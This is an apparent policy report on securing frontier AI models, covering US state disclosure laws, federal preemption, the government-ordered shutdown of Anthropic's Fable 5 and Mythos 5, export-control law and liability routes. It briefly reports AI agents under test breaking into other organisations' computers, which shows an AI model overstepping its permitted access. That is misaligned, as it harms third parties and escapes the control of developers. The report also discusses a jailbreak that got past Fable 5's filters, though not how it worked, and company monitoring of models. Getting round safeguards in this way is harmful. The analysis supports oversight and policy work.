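The best argument for this approach is that the developer knows things a legislature does not. Its staff know where every copy of the weights is, who needs to work with them and what attacks the company has already seen. A legislature might require two-person approval just as one company builds hardware that never outputs the complete weights, which would make the second approval a waste of time for that company.

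The same knowledge is a reason to compel disclosure. California's working group compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers know the most about what their models can do, and they could likewise keep it to themselves. The three laws require a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. Many companies already published such documents, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that they varied widely in depth, so a model could look safer just because its company had written more. A common list of topics makes the documents easier to compare.

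The laws also make it harder to abandon a promise quietly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce. A company may no longer make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its plan, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that materially changes its plan has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

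Plans can also change faster than statutes. The developer must review its plan every year, and if it adds a better way to protect its weights, that commitment becomes binding without new legislation. The thresholds that determine which developers must have a plan are harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust them, but now only the legislature can, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology.

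Disclosure laws can also start sooner, because nobody has to write technical standards first. SB 53 took effect about three months after it became law, while most of the federal SAFE proposal would need 18 months. Illinois, however, chose to wait 18 months before requiring its plans and audits.

### The developer that promises little

The approach's weakness is that a developer can comply by promising little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer must explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks, but a short, vague explanation may be enough.

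The law even gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer risks a lawsuit if it promises to keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service and falls short, but it risks almost nothing by promising "appropriate access controls". A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording, so making plans binding could make them less ambitious. A specific promise also may not last. The company whose managers dropped the second approval could have rewritten its plan first, without anyone's consent, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

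Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company keeps the promises it does make. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's verdict that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing frontier AI and found only partial or vague alignment.

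The security of model weights is the hardest part of a plan to verify. All three laws let a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity. This is reasonable, since a full account of how a company stores its weights would help a thief, but it means outsiders are least likely to see the part of the plan that matters most for theft. They can compare two companies' test results for biological weapons more easily than two storage systems described in general terms.

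Defenders reply that a thin plan is still useful because it is public. The plan has to address ten topics, so a developer with nothing to say about insider theft must leave a visible gap or write something evasive, and legislators can use either as evidence for a stricter law. The company's staff can also report a problem. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who tell the attorney general that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Someone on the security team would probably notice that the second approval had lapsed. However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and a late amendment removed contractors.

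This is a good defence of disclosure as a first step, but a much less convincing case for disclosure alone as a way to secure model weights, because public pressure works only if the public can tell a good plan from a bad one. Independent assessors already grade the published plans, but they too have to rely on what the companies choose to reveal.

New York and Illinois have each fixed part of the problem. A plan that mentions only "appropriate access controls" is hard to defend as a description "in detail", so New York's attorney general could argue that the company had not published a compliant plan. New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

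The Illinois auditor can see the unredacted plan and any other material the audit reasonably requires. The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Such an auditor would probably catch the missing second approval. But the audit measures the company against its own plan, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The state receives only a redacted copy of the report. A law that combined New York's demand for detail with the Illinois audit would be considerably stronger than either law alone, but it would still lack a minimum level of security.

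### Putting SB 53 into practice

A year after SB 53 became law, California still had to decide how much to require of companies. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify several open choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their plans should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect California's early decisions to shape how it manages AI risks for years. This seems especially true of decisions about detail, because if the state accepts a few vague plans without complaint, other companies have little reason to write better ones.

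The study defends SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. The law lets them require evidence now and decide on stricter rules later. But the study also says that California must build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An obvious first step towards better incident reporting would be to require developers to report any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

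Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies tell them. SB 53 provides few tools for this. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The attorney general can sue, but the act gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's systems. Some of the authors are close to the policy they assess. Cuéllar, who helped lead the original working group, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

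California has since begun to regulate the people who would do the verifying. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

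According to Xinhua, California's new AI laws govern who may conduct an audit, not which companies must pay for one, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a new obligation on developers. California is therefore preparing a supply of auditors but has not restored the audit requirement it cut from SB 53 in 2025. Illinois will have had a year of mandatory audits by the time the registry is due, which should give California some evidence on whether to restore the requirement.

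The first official evidence about SB 53 is due sooner. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on critical incidents, and the attorney general must send them one on disclosures by employees. The definition of an incident is so narrow that if the incident report listed no thefts, legislators would still have almost no evidence of whether any had occurred.

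### Whether federal law will override the states

Developers that operate nationwide must follow all three laws, and lawyers disagree about how much of a burden this is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as similar enough to form a de facto national standard, whereas Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The main duties are nearly identical, and a company can handle the biggest differences by reporting every incident within 72 hours and paying for the Illinois audit. But more states may follow, and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

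The Trump administration has opposed such laws from the start. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The administration can override, or preempt, a state law only if Congress passes a statute or a court finds that the law conflicts with existing federal law.

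Congress came closer to this in mid-2026. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the draft that preceded their FRONTIER Act. The draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft that Stan described also included an override, but the three main federal bills no longer include one. No federal statute overrides the three state laws, so California's remains in force and the first duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027.

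The states have planned for the possibility of new federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal rule in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal rule includes equivalent independent audits. That condition protects the audits only while Congress leaves states free to set it, so a national law that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

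## The case for treating developers as national security sites

A developer could follow its security plan in full, pass the Illinois audit, and still lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. Supporters of state protection think no company can defend itself against such a service, so the government should direct the security of the leading developers and help pay for it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares these developers to private nuclear facilities and calls leaving them to fend off a state "a recipe for failure".

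Arnold lists some weaknesses that no company could fix. He cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and Chinese-made parts that could contain back doors but have no alternative supplier. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission on China that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. This is evidence of ability and motive, but there is still no confirmed theft to support Arnold's view that Chinese intelligence "probably" has access to model weights already.

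An engineer who wants to sell an AI company's model weights might find a buyer that is really a foreign intelligence service posing as a competitor. The company can check the engineer's background and read its logs, but it cannot intercept the buyer's messages, run informants abroad or arrest anyone. An intelligence agency might learn of the plan before the engineer downloads anything. It could then warn the company, provided someone there had the necessary security clearance.

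Arnold would scale the controls to the risk. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated, and developers of intermediate ones would disclose their safety tests and keep sensitive assets, such as weights, secret. For the highest-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The government would share the cost. In the earlier example, where the controls cost $50 million but were worth only $10 million to the company, a public contribution of $40 million would be enough to make the company willing to adopt them.

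The public contribution would also subsidise very rich companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion. Public money is therefore easier to justify for things only a state can supply, such as intelligence and vetting, than for ordinary locks and encryption.

*After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, sets out a "national security playbook" of ten recommendations that rely much more on help than on orders. The White House would work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI on standards for high-security data centres, and with industry on a small pilot to find out what it costs to run models under such protection. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defends government systems against it, would offer developers voluntary help detecting threats. Intelligence agencies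 would track rivals' progress, with agreed triggers for a response, and CAISI would receive at least $84 million a year. Others go much further than a pilot and call for a sprint to SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that laboratory security should be "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Taken literally, this means that a company could not decline the government's help. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, borrowing from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Under its proposal, federal agencies would publish hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards, and examiners would work inside the companies. The nuclear analogy suits the buildings better than the model weights,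 because an inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the originals.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government first forced a frontier model off the market in June 2026, and its concern was misuse, not theft. In April, Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of organisations because it considered the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, an arrangement called trusted access. The public version, Fable 5, had filters that redirected risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model.

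Officials were already uneasy about the partner list. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, before Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

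Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Its researchers told Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At 1 p.m. the next day, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times (2026) reported that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

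The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the president, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* accused the company of brushing the concerns aside. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call included a demand to withdraw the model but no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 but offered to repair it, and an official who wanted it offline at once counted that as a refusal.

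The more important disagreement is technical and concerns how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the findings were minor and that other public models could match them. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tested, including several much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result. Administration officials maintained that the bypass gave users dangerous abilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction was out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published evidence that would settle the dispute, and most of the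 public evidence comes from Anthropic or people it briefed.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from its licence requirement. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic trained a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

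### Whether using a model counts as an export

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that the Commerce Department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the department require a company to get a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement privately and with immediate effect, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

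The hard part is showing that serving a model to users abroad counts as exporting it. When somebody in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only an answer crosses the border. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

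For users inside the United States, the order relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. The rule applies to a foreign employee who handles the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it does not apply to a customer, who never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a customer can extract much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay answers that the rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though a programmer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

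Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal framework plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be a controlled export. But this would justify controls only on particular answers. To ban all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, so the legal argument again depends on the disputed facts.

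The country provision is also a poor basis for a worldwide ban. The risk that Chinese military intelligence might use Fable 5 is a reason to keep it from Chinese users, whom Anthropic says it already blocked, and perhaps from anyone who might act for them. It is a much weaker reason to bar a hospital in France. Lutnick cited this risk in his letter, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, but he did not explain in the letter which intelligence uses the models made possible. Another lawyer, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the wording was so poor that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

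No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore use the same theory again. A company that depends on the government's goodwill would have only hours to decide whether to obey the order or risk prosecution to test it, and most would obey.

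### Enforcing safeguards without a standard

Nine hours after the government's call, the order had ended all use of both models outside the company. Such speed is valuable if a served model's safeguards fail in a way that lets attackers do serious damage.

Export law is badly suited to preventing misuse because it restricts access by nationality, not conduct. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer on a work visa could not have accessed it to repair the filter. Rozenshtein similarly argues that controls on the weights could lock out the researchers needed to fix a problem. Any plan to turn developers into sites that require security clearance has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because many of their staff are foreign.

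The order also contained no test that Anthropic could have passed in advance. Nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a rule that any bypass justifies a recall would keep every frontier model off the market. The government did not openly adopt such a rule. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. This is a coherent reason to hold Fable 5 to a higher standard, but the case for the order then depends on whether the bypass gave users abilities that weaker models lacked. The government could have had CAISI check this before it acted. The only CAISI finding that Anthropic reports came afterwards and was favourable.

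Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale's four criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, including weaker models; how many different tasks it works for; how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack; and how easily an attacker could find out about it. By Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. That is a reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring, but the criteria themselves are sensible. A regulator could set a score above which the developer must restrict a model at once, and a lower one above which it has a week to make repairs.

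Enforcement achieved modest results. The new filter closes one route but blocks more harmless coding requests, which hinders defenders who use the model to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also made broader promises to give government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for joint research. These promises may do more for security than the filter, but they were negotiated with one company, and the Commerce Department could have asked for them without shutting anything down. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for options between those extremes.

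The episode may also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. Amazon told its partner about a flaw, as a responsible researcher should, and within days its partner's best product was offline. Another company that finds a flaw in a model it has invested in, or sells through its own cloud service, might hesitate to tell an official. A predictable scale would help here too, since anyone who reported a minor flaw could expect a minor response.

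*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. The request carried no disclosed penalty, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

### Reviews and audits by agreement

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to avoid this kind of confrontation. It directs the defence, treasury and intelligence agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, as LaCasse notes in *Unpacking the White House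 executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. The order also sets up a body in the Treasury to coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities. It states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The review framework has developed out of public view. In early August the White House invited companies to review a draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Lawmakers meanwhile attacked a strategy that Tucker (2026) describes as "ad-hoc" in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret*. In October Conner asked whether the unpublished framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

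The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 18 September (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*), would require the NSA to review models before their release. Executive Order 14409 makes this step voluntary. A statute would give reviewers a clear legal basis, which Lutnick's order lacked. The NSA knows more than a civilian agency about how states attack computer systems, but it is less obviously qualified to judge how much a model could help with biological weapons. Because the NSA works in secret, outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether its decisions were consistent.

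Trump chose a milder course on 29 September, when he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for breaking into systems without permission. An internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

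In October the administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It can ask developers to report incidents, but no federal AI statute obliges them to answer. Anthropic, however, promised in its June settlement to inform the government of malicious activity, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. The most coercive federal reporting duty therefore applies to one developer, under terms that the public has not seen in full.

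The accord had no dates until early December. After a meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that they are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a first board review by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December, receive no findings for a year, and still meet the deadline for hiring one. The auditors would also be checking controls that the companies have not finished designing.

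These steps do little to stop foreign intelligence services from copying model weights, the problem that supporters of state protection started with. The executive order concerns what models can do, and the accord, as Mascellino describes it, concerns how companies monitor them. Neither offers the state's help against such theft, although the argument for involving the state is most convincing there. Officials may have begun with model releases because they are visible and easy to stop.

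### Secrecy, hearings and scope

Some secrecy is reasonable. A public test of hacking ability could show attackers what a model is good at, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. But the government also withheld information that would not help attackers, such as who may become a trusted partner and what a company must do to get a licence requirement lifted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST, the government's standards institute, publish criteria for trusted partners.

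The lack of a hearing is harder to defend. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter lifting the controls provides for no notice, hearing or appeal if the Commerce Department reimposes them, and sets no criteria for doing so. The firm represented Legion LegalTech against the government, but these omissions are plain from the terms it quotes. Customers had no say either, although they lost a service they had paid for. An emergency may justify acting first, but a rapid hearing could follow, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. If the government had had to defend its evidence before a judge within a week, it would have had a strong reason to check Anthropic's claims about weaker models before acting.

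On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them all against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, later led the July FRONTIER Act. A published threshold would answer most of their questions. Without one, a developer that meets every expectation it knows of can still lose its product, while a favoured company with a similar model may keep selling.

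### When the supervisor is also a customer

A state that supervises AI developers may want to use their models in ways that a safeguard would prevent. This led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States.

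After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred government employees from using Anthropic's technology in late February and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Wingrove and Metz date the formal designation to March. No American company had received that label before. The designation barred military contractors from using Anthropic's models in Pentagon work. Anthropic went to court. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, though he finds the later export order plausible.

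The government has a serious substantive argument. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the armed forces behave, and a general may reasonably object to a supplier that can veto a lawful operation. But a lawful use can still be harmful. Surveillance law was largely written when human analysts had to read what the state collected, whereas a model can read all of it. A limit in a contract may be one of the few restraints in place until legislators update the law.

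It is unclear whether the June order was retaliation. Hegseth welcomed it as proof that he had been right to expel the company, and no other developer received such a letter. But Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon's finding was real, officials had worried about the partner list for separate reasons, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if it had meant to ruin the company. The evidence fits a real security concern made worse by mutual distrust at least as well as it fits retaliation.

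The conflict of interest exists whatever the answer. LaCasse reports that Hegseth led the faction in the administration that wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models, because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. His department was therefore pressing for stricter control over everyone else's access while demanding fewer limits on its own. If the same officials could delay a release, a developer would have to consider how refusing a military contract might affect its next product, and it might give in even if nobody threatened it.

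Congress could reduce this danger by separating the two roles. A civilian agency could decide on releases under published criteria, with appeals to a court, and a law could forbid the agency to consider a company's military contracts. The research centres in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal would be only a partial check, because several depend on Defense Department funding. The NSA could give developers the threat warnings they need without having any power over releases. But the NSA is also part of the Defense Department, and a company that relied on it for protection would find it harder to refuse the Pentagon.

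## The case for ordinary cybersecurity law and liability

Some critics of special AI regimes think existing law already covers most of what can go wrong. Security engineers have long known how to isolate and monitor a test system, consumer protection agencies punish companies for careless security, and people harmed by a company can sue it. On this view, officials should apply these laws to AI developers before creating a new licence or putting the military in charge.

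The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, bases its version of the argument on incidents in 2026 in which AI agents that developers were testing broke into other organisations' computers. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, say the companies neglected basic precautions when they tested models on internet-connected systems, and that ordinary security protocols would probably have prevented the break-ins. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, list stronger isolation and monitoring among the practices that would have helped. EFF is open to some new legislation, but it wants lawmakers to focus on risks that these incidents have demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law.

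Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rely more on the courts. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that he told a House committee on 15 September that developers should be "liable for what they build and generate", and complained that they were asking for liability shields or antitrust waivers instead. An antitrust waiver would let rivals agree on safety measures while leaving them liable for any harm. But a company that asks for a liability shield presumably thinks someone could otherwise sue it and win.

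EFF's evidence supports only part of the argument. If standard precautions would have prevented the break-ins, courts can already apply those precautions as the standard and need not wait for an agency to write one. But the same laws were in force when the companies skipped the precautions. Supporters of liability can answer that no developer had yet lost such a case, and that companies will take more care once one does. Whether a developer loses will depend on what a claimant has to prove.

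### Negligence

A claimant who sues for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused them harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would do $5 billion of damage. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year, so a developer that omits it is negligent. If the attack happens, the developer owes the victims $5 billion.

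The result is very sensitive to P. If the true chance were 0.3%, the expected loss would be $15 million and the developer could reasonably leave the safeguard out. P is hard for a claimant to estimate because there are few past attacks to count and the developer holds the test results and logs. But a claimant whose case survives the early stages can demand internal documents, which readers of a published security plan cannot do. A developer also cannot escape liability just by showing that its rivals were equally lax. In a 1932 case, Hand held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them either.

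Many American courts do not let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger whose negligence caused them. A patient who suffers physical harm when an attack shuts down a hospital therefore has a much stronger claim than a supplier that loses a week's orders.

Causation is usually the hardest element to prove in a misuse case, because somebody else committed the crime. If a gang uses a developer's hosted model to break into a hospital, the developer will argue that the gang's decision was the real cause. Lawyers call this a superseding cause, and it ends the developer's responsibility. The main exception is for a crime the defendant should have foreseen, especially if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock, for example, may be liable for what an intruder does. A developer is in a similar position if its own tests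 showed that the model could break into hospitals and it released the model without filters. It has a much better defence if it had good filters and the gang found a new jailbreak. Even if the developer was careless, the hospital has to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, and the developer will say the gang could have used another model.

If the engineer from the earlier examples steals the weights and sells them to the gang, the hospital has to persuade a court to hold the developer liable despite two crimes by other people, the theft and the attack. The nearest precedents may be cases about drivers who leave their keys in an unlocked car. American courts have disagreed for decades about whether the driver is liable if a thief takes the car and runs somebody over, so the hospital could not be confident of winning.

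### Defective products

Product liability appears easier for claimants because, in its strict form, they don't have to prove carelessness. They must show that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused physical injury or property damage. For design defects, though, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which brings back most of Hand's weighing of the burden of precautions against the expected harm.

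It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product, since American courts have often treated software as a service or as information. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, but only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas expressed in the chatbot's answers. Under that ruling, a model's lack of account checks would more easily count as a design defect than the instructions it gave a criminal.

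The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products. A maker's liability for a defect is not reduced when a third party, such as a hacker exploiting a security flaw, also contributes to the damage. But only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data or property used purely for professional purposes. The hospital therefore could not sue over its records, although its patients could sue over their injuries.

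These rules do little about stolen weights or internal tests, because in both cases the developer can say that it never put the model on the market.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act without an injured claimant and before any injury occurs. The FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. To prove deception, the agency must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

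The agency has used both tests in dozens of data-security cases since the early 2000s. Its most useful precedent for AI concerns Wyndham, a hotel group that hackers broke into three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that it could not have treated its customers unfairly because it was itself a victim of the crimes. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015, because a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if someone else's crime was the more direct cause. A third party's crime is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a regulator than for a private claimant suing in negligence.

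In 2018 another appeals court limited what the FTC can order. It threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to run a reasonable security programme without specifying what that involved. An order against an AI developer would therefore have to list specific measures, such as isolated test systems and alerts that staff must answer. The FTC would be writing the kind of rules that supporters of a regulator want, but for one company at a time and after something had gone wrong.

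The agency's financial powers are also weak. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of getting refunds through the courts. Most companies settle and agree to outside assessments, often for 20 years. Those that break the settlement risk penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

### Computer-crime law

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A victim who loses at least $5,000 can usually also sue the attacker. When a gang misuses a model, the gang is the offender. To convict the developer of aiding the crime, prosecutors would have to show that it meant to help. The Act expressly bars suits under it for negligent software design, so a victim cannot use it to sue a developer for weak safeguards.

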